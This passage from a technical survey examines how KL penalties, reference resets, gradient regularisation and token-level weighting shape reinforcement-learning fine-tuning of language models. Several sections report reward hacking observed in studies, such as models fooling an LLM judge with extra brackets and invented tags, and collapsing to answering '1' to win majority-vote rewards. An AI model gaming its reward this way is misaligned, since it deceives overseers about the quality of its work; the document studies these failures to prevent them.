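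Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) give this derivation in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and note that after $n$ fully converged stages, the policy is the one that a fixed reference would give with a coefficient of β/n.

With β at 0.2, the problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts develops as follows:

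| Stage | Success rate | Divergence from latest reference (nats) | Divergence from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.78 | 6.43 |
| 3 | 99.97% | 0.04 | 6.90 |

In the second stage, the policy's divergence from the original model grows by almost six nats, but the penalty applies to only 1.78 nats. Keeping the original reference and setting the coefficient to β/i in stage $i$ gives the same optimum at the end of every stage. If only the optimum mattered, resetting the reference would be a roundabout way of reducing β.

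### Why the paths differ

Gradient steps do not follow the exponential weighting exactly. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: the best, with reward 1 and probability 10%; a good one, with reward 0.9 and probability 80%; and a useless one, with reward 0 and probability 10%. The average reward is 0.82. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient of the average reward with respect to that logit is the answer's probability times its reward minus the average. The gradient is 0.018 for the best answer and 0.064 for the good one, which is larger because the good answer is more common.

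One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward to 0.831 but lowers the best answer's probability from 10% to 9.7%. The exact weighting with β = 1 would have raised that probability to 11.6%.

The best answer soon recovers in this example, but Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a case in which the loss is far worse. The original model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. They train it with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, using exact gradients and a separate logit for each answer. The average reward rises throughout, yet the best answer becomes exponentially rare before it recovers. While it is rare, the gradient almost vanishes. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the highest possible reward grows exponentially with $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

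Huang and colleagues call this coverage collapse and prove that it can happen at any strength of KL penalty towards a fixed reference. The coefficient β must be of order ε or smaller for the policy to end up within ε of the best reward. A penalty that weak begins to pull the policy back only after the probability of the best answer has fallen almost to zero.

Resets remove the need for such a small coefficient. With a large β, each stage requires only a modest change to the policy, and the gradient remains informative throughout. Huang and colleagues prove that if every stage ends close enough to its own optimum, every intermediate policy gives a best answer at least half as often as the original model did for most prompts. They also analyse simplified versions of PPO and GRPO with resets, in which training adjusts weights on fixed features of the text. In the case where REINFORCE failed,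 the number of steps their version of PPO without clipping needs grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially.

The proof shows that coverage collapse is possible, not how often it occurs. It treats a whole answer as a single choice, and its guarantees for complete algorithms don't extend to networks whose features also change. "Best" means best according to the training reward, so if an exploit scores highest, the same guarantee ensures that the model can still produce it.

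### Elastic Reset, TR-DPO and averaged references

An early related method, Elastic Reset (2023), resets the policy rather than the reference. According to Ackermann and colleagues, it keeps a running average of the policy's weights, periodically replaces the policy with that average, and then starts a new average from the original model. This reverses some of the policy's drift, whereas resetting the reference leaves the drift in place.

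Trust Region DPO (TR-DPO) added reference resets to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a direct alignment algorithm that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The resets were meant to prevent a common problem in DPO, where the preferred answer becomes less likely along with the rejected one. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this rationale doesn't apply to GRPO, because GRPO learns from its own samples and doesn't have this problem.

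The reference can also move continuously. Zhang and Ba's EMA Policy Gradient uses an exponential moving average of the policy's weights:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow a\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}+(1-a)\,\theta$$

If the policy moves at a steady speed, the average trails it by about $a/(1-a)$ updates. When $a$ is 0.995, the lag is about 200 updates, which is also the average age of a reference that a developer replaces every 400 updates. In both cases the penalty discourages fast movement but doesn't limit how far the policy can move in total.

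### Resets in DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known run with resets. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a pretrained model, rewarding correct answers and the required format. The company set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference every 400 steps, or 204,800 generated answers. Over 10,400 steps, pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

That makes 26 stages. If each had converged on raw rewards, the result would have matched a fixed reference with a β of about 0.00004. The stages were much too short to converge, since accuracy kept rising for thousands of steps. DeepSeek explains that the policy can move far from its starting point over so many steps, and that resets balance exploration against training stability. The report doesn't compare this run with one that kept the original reference, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence of what the resets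 did. Part of the gain came in a jump after step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length.

NVIDIA's ProRL (2025) made resetting the reference central to prolonged training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey since updated, summarises the reasoning. Training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated divergence eventually dominates the objective, and a reset removes that divergence.

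*Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes such a recipe run by run. Training started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already write long chains of reasoning. In NVIDIA's view, the arguments for dropping the KL penalty apply mainly to models without that preparation. NVIDIA set β to 0.0001. It reset both the reference and the optimiser state, mostly when validation scores fell sharply or stopped improving.

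Late in the first run, training became unstable and validation scores fell. The second run began with a reset but otherwise used the same settings, and the scores improved again. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples per prompt and the maximum length. Across all the runs, pass@1 rose by 14.7 percentage points on mathematics, 13.9 on coding and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

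The second run is the most informative about resets, because NVIDIA changed nothing else. But a reset in this recipe also clears the optimiser's accumulated averages, which could restore stability on its own. The explanation that the penalty had come to dominate is also doubtful, because the coefficient is so small. With k3 in the loss, the penalty adds β(ρ − 1) to a token's weight in the update, where ρ is the reference's probability for the token divided by the policy's. The advantage is typically around 1 in size, so ρ would have to be about 10,000 to match it at a β of 0.0001. Since ρ averages 1 over the policy's own samples, at most one token in 10,000 can have a ratio that high.

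Rare tokens of this kind could still cause the sudden spikes in divergence that NVIDIA observed. A small pull in a constant direction can also add up while the rewards of different samples partly cancel. Neither effect is a clear reason to expect resetting the reference to work better than reducing β further.

### Resets compared with a smaller coefficient

Ackermann and colleagues tested that alternative directly. If resets help only by stopping the penalty from dominating, a smaller β should do as well.

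The task was to summarise Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiment on overoptimisation, a large "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. Ackermann and colleagues trained the smaller proxy reward models on about 278,000 pairs of summaries labelled by the gold model. They then fine-tuned four language models with Dr. GRPO, resetting the reference model every 200 steps in most runs. The table gives the percentage of summaries that the gold model scored above the reference summary for the same post.

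| Model | Before reinforcement learning | DPO | TR-DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO, resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resetting the reference improved three of the four models by 8 to 16 points and made no real difference to the fourth. For the Pythia models, Ackermann and colleagues tuned β separately for each method, trying values from 0.03 to 0.1 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets.

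On Pythia 1B, they also compared a run with resets at a β of 0.3 to a run without resets at a β of 0.06. The two should have the same optimum after five stages. At about that point, their proxy rewards were similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets. None of the fixed coefficients they tried matched resets, either in final score or in score at the same divergence from the original model.

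The third comparison used the schedule β/i with a fixed reference, which has the same optimum at the end of every stage as resetting the reference. This schedule clearly outperformed a constant β but did worse than resets, so the benefit of resets cannot come from the optimum alone. Coverage collapse does not directly explain the benefit either. That theory concerns how fast the training reward rises, but here the gold scores differed at about the same training reward.

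### The flatness explanation

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the reward around the policy. They argue that reward hacking often exploits a sharp peak, where a small change in an answer produces a large change in its score. The argument has three steps:

- Training that keeps the gradient small favours flat regions, where small changes to the model's weights hardly affect the average reward.
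- In a flat region, the policy rarely produces two similar answers with very different proxy rewards.
- If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, a proxy that jumps between them must be wrong about at least some of them. A flat region therefore contains fewer errors of this kind.

Measurements on Pythia 1B fit the argument. After each reset, the gradient spiked and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the policy became less sensitive to small random changes in its weights, and the proxy's scores matched the gold model's more closely. The next stage started from this region, where the proxy was more accurate, and the penalty kept the policy near it. A declining β with a fixed reference does not do this.

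This implies that resets should not come too soon. Ackermann and colleagues found it important to keep training after the reward stopped rising, and longer stages generally gave better results but took more compute. Huang and colleagues' theory also requires each stage to get close to its optimum before the next reset.

The proof assumes that the policy draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, and that true quality changes smoothly with some measure of distance between answers. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct answer wrong. The proof also covers only sharp errors in the reward model. If the model overrates a whole style of writing, the policy can settle in a region where the reward is flat but too high.

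If flatness is the cause, pursuing it directly should also work. Ackermann and colleagues therefore dropped the KL penalty and maximised

$$J-\gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $J$ is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength of the new term. They call this gradient regularisation. To estimate its effect, the program moves the weights slightly along the gradient, calculates the gradient again from the same outputs and uses the difference between the two. In their experiments on the MATH problems, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

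They tested it on grade-school maths problems with two kinds of reward. One came from a program that checked the final answer, and the other from a small language model that received the correct answer and scored the solution. The table gives percentage accuracy on test problems.

| Method | Program, 0.5B | Program, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
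| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, models learned to mislead the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. The penalty prevented most of that damage. When the program did the checking, the penalty had almost no effect on the larger model but lowered the smaller one's accuracy by eight points. Ackermann and colleagues did not tune β for these runs, so a smaller value might have reduced accuracy less.

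Gradient regularisation did best in every column, which supports the idea that flatness matters. This result is weaker evidence that flatness explains why resets work. In a small additional test on the Reddit task, Pythia 1B scored at most 58.4% with gradient regularisation, compared with 78.1% with resets in the main comparison. The additional test used a single seed and may have differed in other settings, but it suggests that resets have some benefit beyond flatness.

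### The lost anchor

Resetting the reference leaves total drift from the original model unlimited, because the penalty in each stage limits only the drift since the last reset. An exploit that spreads in one stage becomes part of the next stage's reference, so the penalty no longer discourages it.

In the earlier example, the reference model produces an output once in a million samples, and that output scores 1.5, compared with 1 for an ordinary good answer. With a fixed reference and β at 0.1, the rare output's share at the optimum is 0.05%, however long training lasts. With resets at the same β, its share reaches 7% after two fully converged stages and 92% after three. The third stage is penalised for only 2.2 nats of divergence, although the policy is by then 12.5 nats from the original model. A valuable discovery with the same score and initial probability would spread at the same rate.

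Resets can also hide the reference drift that Verma describes, because the logged divergence returns to zero each time. Measuring the divergence from the original model as well, without penalising it, keeps the drift visible.

Developers have relied on other protections. NVIDIA's third run ended when the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop. A reset alone would have made that behaviour part of the reference, so NVIDIA added a penalty for answers that did not end properly. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning because they were prone to reward hacking in large-scale training. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's final phase because it had found that more steps could lead to hacking. GARDO, a method for image generators, resets the reference when the divergence crosses a threshold.

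The best evidence on this objection comes from another experiment, in which Ackermann and colleagues trained models to follow general instructions. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, they repeated the whole process three times, from supervised training to the reward model to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 Nano, which had also provided the preference labels, compared the models' answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won.

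| Method | Repetition 1 | Repetition 2 | Repetition 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 25.1 | 27.6 | 38.5 |
| KL penalty, resets | 22.3 | 27.1 | 42.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.3 | 29.2 | 40.2 |

Resets did best in the third repetition, which had the most accurate reward model, but did slightly worse than a fixed reference in the other two. On a smaller model, resets won 17.4% of comparisons, against 16.9% for a fixed reference, and on a larger one they won 49.2%, against 52.8%. The differences are small and there were few runs, but the results of the three repetitions are what we would expect if resets amplify whatever the reward favours. The large advantage on the Reddit task does not carry over to every reward model.

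A developer could restore the anchor by using two penalties at once, with coefficient $\beta_0$ towards the original model and $\beta_1$ towards the most recent reference. If every stage converges, the policy approaches

$$\pi\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta_0}$$

as the number of resets grows, where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model. The coefficient $\beta_1$ affects only how quickly the policy gets there. In principle, this would retain the gradual path that resets provide while limiting the total drift. However, $\beta_0$ then has the role that β had with a fixed reference, and it restrains discoveries as much as exploits.

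## Applying the penalty unevenly across tokens

Schedules and resets change the penalty during training, but at each step they apply the same coefficient β to every token. A uniform coefficient may be wrong within a single answer, because most tokens finish words, copy numbers or carry out routine steps, while a few determine whether the answer is correct.

If the policy drifts from the reference model by 0.005 nats at each position of a 1,000-token answer, the total is 5 nats, and the answer may be exactly as good as before. A change to a single token can also add about 5 nats, if the reference model produces that token once in 150 attempts and the policy makes it almost certain. A uniform coefficient penalises both changes about equally. FRPO adds later divergence to each token's penalty, whereas the methods below vary the coefficient itself from token to token.

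### Critical tokens in an addition

In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) studied addition, a task small enough to trace every error. They pretrained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers with up to N digits, then used reinforcement learning to train it on numbers one or two digits longer. The reward was 1 for a correct final sum and 0 otherwise.

The model writes out its working on a scratchpad. To add 1381 and 1328, it lists the digits as [1,3,8,1] and [1,3,2,8], adds the last pair and records the 9. On the next line it copies the remaining digits, [1,3,8] and [1,3,2], and adds the last pair. It repeats this until no digits are left. A model trained only on shorter numbers tends to make mistakes while copying. It closes the bracket where a comma should introduce another digit, or it skips a digit, and then solves a shorter problem than the one in the prompt.

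Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens at these points critical tokens. A critical token meets two conditions:

- If the model gets it wrong, the final answer will almost certainly be wrong, because the model does not correct itself.
- The pretrained model is much less certain about it than about the rest of the output.

With N = 3, certainty on critical tokens was 0.33 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the average on other tokens. The gap was 0.21 with N = 5 and 0.13 with N = 7, so critical tokens stood out less in models with broader pretraining.

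### Weighting the penalty by certainty

Their modified penalty multiplies each token's log-ratio by the reference model's certainty at that position, raised to a power $\nu$:

$$\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[c^{\,\nu}\,\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big],\qquad c=1-\frac{H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}{H_{\max}}$$

Here $H(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the entropy of the reference model's distribution over the next token, and $H_{\max}$ is the highest possible entropy, which is the log of the vocabulary size. Certainty is 1 if the reference model puts all its probability on one token and 0 if it gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

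The table gives the weight for a hypothetical vocabulary of 20 characters when the reference model divides its probability between two of them.

| Reference probabilities | Certainty | Weight, ν = 1 | Weight, ν = 10 | Weight, ν = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.99% and 0.01% | 0.9997 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.981 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.06 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.796 | 0.80 | 0.10 | Practically 0 |

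Vassoyan and colleagues used an exponent ν of 150 in their main experiment. With a small exponent, even a token that the reference model gets wrong 30% of the time would keep most of its penalty. Setting ν to 150 removes the penalty on such tokens and leaves it almost intact where the reference model's confidence is very close to 100%. The penalty is already much weaker at 99% confidence, so the exponent has to suit how confident the pretrained model typically is.

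### Results on eight-digit additions

The main comparison used a model pretrained on additions with up to seven digits and then trained on eight. Before reinforcement learning, this model solved 49% of additions in which both numbers had eight digits, and 69% when their lengths could differ. It learned markedly better with the weighted penalty than with the standard one. With the weighted penalty, the probability of a correct prediction on critical tokens rose and stayed high, whereas with the standard penalty it rose for a while but kept falling back to its initial level. The difference was clearest on two of the six critical tokens tracked, since the model already did well on the others.

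The log-odds rule for the optimum explains why the probability fell back. The coefficient β was 5, and choosing the right token can raise the expected reward by at most 1. If training used unscaled rewards, the optimum could raise a token's log-odds by at most 0.2. That would take a probability of 70% only to 74%, and any further rise would have been temporary.

A smaller uniform coefficient would also have relaxed this limit, but Vassoyan and colleagues don't report testing one, so part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty overall. Their tests of other exponents give some evidence that the unevenness matters too. Averaged over nine random seeds, exponents from 10 to 500 did slightly better than the standard penalty, with wide error margins, but performance dropped drastically at 10,000. In the example above, an exponent of 10,000 reduces the weight to 0.03 even for the 99.99% token,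 so routine tokens seem to need some penalty.

The experiment used a small model on a toy task, with a scratchpad so rigid that the model had almost no choice of wording. Under those conditions, the tokens the model is uncertain about are also the important ones. A critical token is defined as both uncertain and important, but the formula measures only uncertainty.

The method also doesn't help when the reference model is confidently wrong. If that model gives 99.99% probability to closing the bracket when a comma is correct, the penalty on switching to the comma keeps 95% of its strength, and the policy will rarely sample the comma. Vassoyan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not address overconfidence and suggest that a Bayesian estimate, which includes uncertainty about the model itself, would be better in principle.

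### Entropy collapse and KL-Cov

KL-Cov takes almost the opposite approach, penalising only the tiny fraction of tokens that contribute most to the fall in entropy.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run and continued towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A curve with two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, described the relationship between accuracy $R$ and entropy $H$:

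$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. For the Qwen2.5 models, the first 36 training steps were enough to predict accuracy over the next 200 to within about one percentage point. Cui and colleagues conclude that training uses up entropy to raise accuracy, and that accuracy stops improving once the entropy is gone. They note that runs with other models or with data from other policies have shown different patterns.

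To explain the fall, they derive how one update changes the entropy at a given position. If every token has its own logit and training follows the natural policy gradient with learning rate η,

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi}\big(\log\pi,\,A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Entropy falls when likely tokens tend to have high advantages. Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1. If A earns 1 and B earns 0, the covariance is 0.198 and entropy falls. If only B earns the reward, the covariance is −0.198 and entropy rises. Collapse therefore follows from ordinary success, because a competent model's likely tokens are usually the right ones.

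KL-Cov gives every token $i$ in a batch a score:

$$\big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\,\big(A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

The bars denote averages over the batch, and the average score is the batch covariance. A few tokens have extreme scores. At the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the score averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 5.65 over the top 0.02%. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 to only the highest-scoring tokens, which are the top 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and the top 0.02% for the 32-billion-parameter model.

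That penalty measures divergence from the policy that generated the batch, not from the frozen reference model. It is therefore a form of trust region, as *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) also describes it, and does not limit total drift. A companion method, Clip-Cov, excludes a random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update.

The table gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. Clip-higher is DAPO's technique of letting unlikely tokens gain more probability before clipping stops them.

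| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

On the larger model, KL-Cov raised accuracy from 21.8% to 36.8% on AIME 2024, but only from 84.2% to 84.6% on the easier MATH-500. Cui and colleagues also tried an ordinary KL penalty towards the reference model. It kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy, so preserving entropy is not enough on its own to improve accuracy.

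### Which tokens the covariance score selects

The arithmetic suggests that most of the tokens KL-Cov scores highest do not combine high probability with high advantage, although the method is usually described as restraining tokens that do.

A token's log-probability cannot exceed zero, so it can be above the batch average by at most the average entropy. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports an entropy of 0.37 for one model before training. With eight answers per prompt, as in Cui and colleagues' runs, the largest possible advantage is 2.65. If average entropy is similar and the average advantage is near zero, a likely token in a correct answer scores at most about 1. An unlikely token in a wrong answer can score far higher, because its log-probability and advantage are both below average, which makes their product positive, and log-probabilities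 have no lower limit. For example, a token with a probability of 1 in 400 and an advantage of −1 scores about 5.6.

KL-Cov thus seems mainly to protect rare tokens in failed answers. An ordinary update would make these tokens even rarer. In the published pseudo-code, the penalty is the absolute change in the token's log-probability. After an update lowers the probability of a selected token with an advantage of −1, the penalty pushes it up about as strongly as the reward term pushes it down, so the token stays near its old probability. This could help exploration, because one failed answer is weak evidence against any one of its tokens.

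A token's covariance score does not show whether the token made the answer wrong. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so an unusual synonym in a wrong proof scores as highly as an equally unlikely false step. The covariance predicts how an update will change entropy, but the prediction assumes that each token's logit can change independently, which is not true in real networks.

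Later evidence also weakens the link between entropy and accuracy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares several of these methods at two model sizes. Clip-Cov had the best average accuracy at 3 billion parameters (27.75%) and KL-Cov at 7 billion (35.72%), but the accuracy ranking did not follow entropy at either size. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still scored 71.0% on MATH500 with the larger model, compared with 77.2% for the best method. Cui and colleagues had also found no relationship between the entropy level their methods produced and the model's performance. In one 7-billion-parameter run, Clip-Cov's MATH500 accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% between steps 3,600 and 4,000, as answers grew to the length limit and stopped giving a final result. Nearly every attempt then failed, so most updates carried no reward signal and triggered no covariance mask, and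 the run never recovered.

### Entropy thresholds in reasoning models

Other methods for language models are closer to the certainty-weighted penalty. They start from the finding that training on only the highest-entropy 20% of tokens can match or exceed training on all of them (summarised in *ERR+*, 2026). These "forking tokens" are often words where the text switches from one line of reasoning to another.

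Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning*, argue against discarding the other 80% of tokens, because each token depends on the text before it. Their method, Archer, trains on every token but applies a weaker KL penalty and looser clipping to high-entropy tokens. In the responses they examined, high-entropy tokens were mostly words associated with reasoning, while low-entropy tokens tended to be factual or the ends of words. Archer sets the entropy threshold separately for each response. A single threshold at the 80th percentile of a whole batch might classify as few as 4.34% of the tokens in a low-entropy response as high-entropy, and the response's decision points would then get the stronger KL penalty and tighter clipping.

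Liu and colleagues found that removing the KL penalty made training collapse, while a uniform penalty slowed learning and lowered the final scores. This supports an uneven penalty more directly than the addition experiment does, although Archer also varies the clipping.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduces SENT, which uses entropy and covariance to set each token's KL coefficient towards the reference model: 0 for high-entropy tokens, 2 for low-entropy tokens with high covariance and 0.5 for other low-entropy tokens. The table compares SENT with other methods on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, in percentages averaged over six mathematics benchmarks and over 8, 16 and 32 attempts.

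| Method | Pass@k | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 61.6 | 34.9 |
| KL-Cov | 63.0 | 40.6 |
| Clip-Cov | 63.2 | 41.9 |
| Training on high-entropy tokens only | 65.3 | 43.0 |
| SENT | 68.6 | 44.0 |

SENT also orders the training problems from easy to hard, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the token-level penalty. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SENT raised pass@16 on AIME 2025 from 30% to 50%, a difference of only six problems. Training on high-entropy tokens alone did no better than GRPO on most benchmarks with that model, so the benefit of selecting tokens by entropy evidently depends on the model.

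SENT uses the current policy's entropy, whereas Vassoyan and colleagues used the reference model's. If the policy learns to make the right choice at a point where the reference model is unsure, the policy's entropy there drops. SENT then switches from no penalty to a coefficient of at least 0.5 and begins to pull the choice back towards the reference model. This could recreate the reversion that the certainty-weighted penalty was designed to prevent. Because the reference model is frozen, a weight based on its entropy never changes for a given piece of text.

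Neither version detects importance directly. Entropy is fairly high when a model is equally likely to write "so" or "therefore", though the choice hardly matters, and almost zero when the model confidently makes an arithmetic error. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) similarly argues that high entropy mainly reflects uncertainty and does not identify a direction worth exploring. A direct test would continue the answer many times from each candidate token and compare the success rates, but doing this at every position would take a great deal of computation.

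Researchers have therefore tried other substitutes. *GMTS* (2026) keeps the tokens with the largest gradients, where an update would change the model most. *PAEC* (2026) scores each position by how likely it is to affect later reasoning, and adds a penalty only when the combined entropy at high-scoring positions falls below a level set at the start of training. This avoids adding randomness when the model already has enough, but still depends on the score identifying the right positions.

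### Masking the answer span

The tokens that state the final answer are decisive by definition, and a program can find them without estimating entropy. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, study these tokens in training without ground-truth labels. The usual method in that setting, majority voting, samples several answers to a problem and rewards those that agree with the most common one. The model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

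In one run, Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned to answer "1" to nearly every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00, the maximum, while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

A uniform KL penalty does little to prevent this collapse, because it sums divergence over all tokens and the collapse involves very few of them. Suppose that, after a page of reasoning towards a different number, the reference model would write "1" once in a million attempts. Training the model to always write "1" there adds 13.8 nats of divergence, which lowers the reward by only 0.07 at the β of 0.005 that Ye and colleagues used. This fits their measurements under majority voting, where divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens but slowly on the reasoning, and the overall KL divergence stayed low even as accuracy approached zero.

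Their method, OM-GRPO, removes the reward's gradient from the answer tokens. The reward still depends on the final answer, but it can directly change only the reasoning and formatting. It is less clear whether the KL penalty still applies to the answer tokens. The main objective keeps the penalty on every token, so the only direct pressure on the answer tokens is towards the reference model. The version in the paper's proof masks the penalty there too, leaving no direct pressure on those tokens.

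The mask made training much more stable. With majority voting, Qwen3-14B-Base peaked at 79.8% accuracy but ended at 75.1%. With OM-GRPO, which also uses a softer voting reward and extra comparisons between answers, it peaked at 80.6% and ended at 80.3%. On three smaller models, removing only the mask lowered the average over nine benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.1 points. With a partial mask, training remained stable when answer tokens kept a quarter of the reward gradient, degraded slowly when they kept half and collapsed quickly when they kept three quarters.

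The decisive tokens needed more freedom to move away from the reference model in the addition task but less here, because the reward for changing them was misleading. We can't tell from a token's entropy or position in the answer whether to weaken or strengthen its penalty unless we also have some idea of how far to trust the reward.

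## Setting the penalty by each sample's advantage

Training already measures how well every output did, in the form of its advantage, and several methods use that number to set the coefficient for the whole output. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, propose the most direct version, ADRPO, which subtracts the advantage from a baseline coefficient:

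$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}+(\beta_0-A)\,\mathcal{L}_D$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the loss that raises the reward, $\mathcal{L}_D$ is the divergence from the reference model, and $\beta_0$ is the coefficient for an output of average quality. The better the output, the weaker the penalty. ADRPO clips $A$ to a range around zero, which keeps the coefficient within fixed limits. It needs no extra network, because the RL algorithm already calculates advantages.

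Fan and colleagues applied this rule to an image generator, two small language models and a model that answers questions about sound. The rule does quite different things in the image and language versions.

### From reward weights to advantages

The image version builds on ORW-CFM-W2, the Wasserstein-regularised method that Fan, Shen and colleagues published earlier in 2025. In each round, the current policy generates a picture $x_1$ for each prompt. The program blends the picture with random noise $x_0$ at a random time $t$, giving $x_t=(1-t)x_0+tx_1$. The straight path from the noise to the picture has velocity $u=x_1-x_0$, and the network learns from the loss

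$$\omega\,\|v-u\|^2+\beta\,\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$$

The weight $\omega$ is never negative and grows with the picture's reward. The second term is the velocity penalty, with a fixed β. Without it, a perfectly fitted policy would multiply each picture's probability by $\omega$ in every round, and after enough rounds it would produce only the highest-scoring pictures.

ORW-CFM-W2 can ignore a poor picture by giving it a weight near zero, but it cannot push the policy away from it. ADRPO replaces $\omega$ with the advantage, which is negative for poor pictures. For Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3), a generator with 2 billion parameters, one round goes as follows:

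1. The current policy generates pictures for a batch of prompts.
2. CLIP, a network that rates how well a picture matches a text, scores each picture. The program subtracts the average score and clips the result to between −1 and 1.
3. The program blends each picture with noise and calculates $u$.
4. It sets the coefficient to $1-A$ and takes a gradient step on $A\|v-u\|^2+(1-A)\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2$.

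### Why the image loss stays bounded

Fan and colleagues present the variable coefficient as a way to balance exploration and exploitation. It also has a simpler function, which appears when we complete the square:

$$A\|v-u\|^2+(\beta_0-A)\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2=\beta_0\Big\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}-\frac{A}{\beta_0}(u-v_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big\|^2+\text{const}$$

The $A$ in the first term cancels the $-A$ in the second, so the curvature of the loss depends only on $\beta_0$. The minimum is at $v_{\mathrm{ref}}+(A/\beta_0)(u-v_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A picture with a positive advantage therefore moves the velocity from $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ towards $u$, and one with a negative advantage of the same size moves it equally far in the opposite direction.

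With a fixed coefficient $\beta$, the curvature would be $\beta+A$. If $A$ fell below $-\beta$, the loss would have no minimum, and training could lower it indefinitely by moving the velocity further from $u$. The table shows where the minimum lies when both coefficients are 1, on a scale where 0 is the reference velocity and 1 is $u$.

| Advantage | ADRPO | Fixed coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
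| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| −0.9 | −0.90 | −9.00 |
| −1 | −1.00 | No minimum |

So signed advantages are dangerous with a fixed coefficient of 1, and ADRPO removes the danger. A fixed coefficient of 2 would also remove it, but the model would move less towards good pictures. The danger doesn't arise in ORW-CFM-W2, because its weights are not negative.

Up to a constant, the same loss equals $\beta_0\|v-v_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2-2A\,(v-v_{\mathrm{ref}})\cdot(u-v_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The first term is a penalty with fixed weight $\beta_0$. The second pushes $v$ along the line from $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $u$, towards $u$ if $A$ is positive and away from it if $A$ is negative. For a single picture, ADRPO therefore changes the form of the reward term as much as the strength of the penalty.

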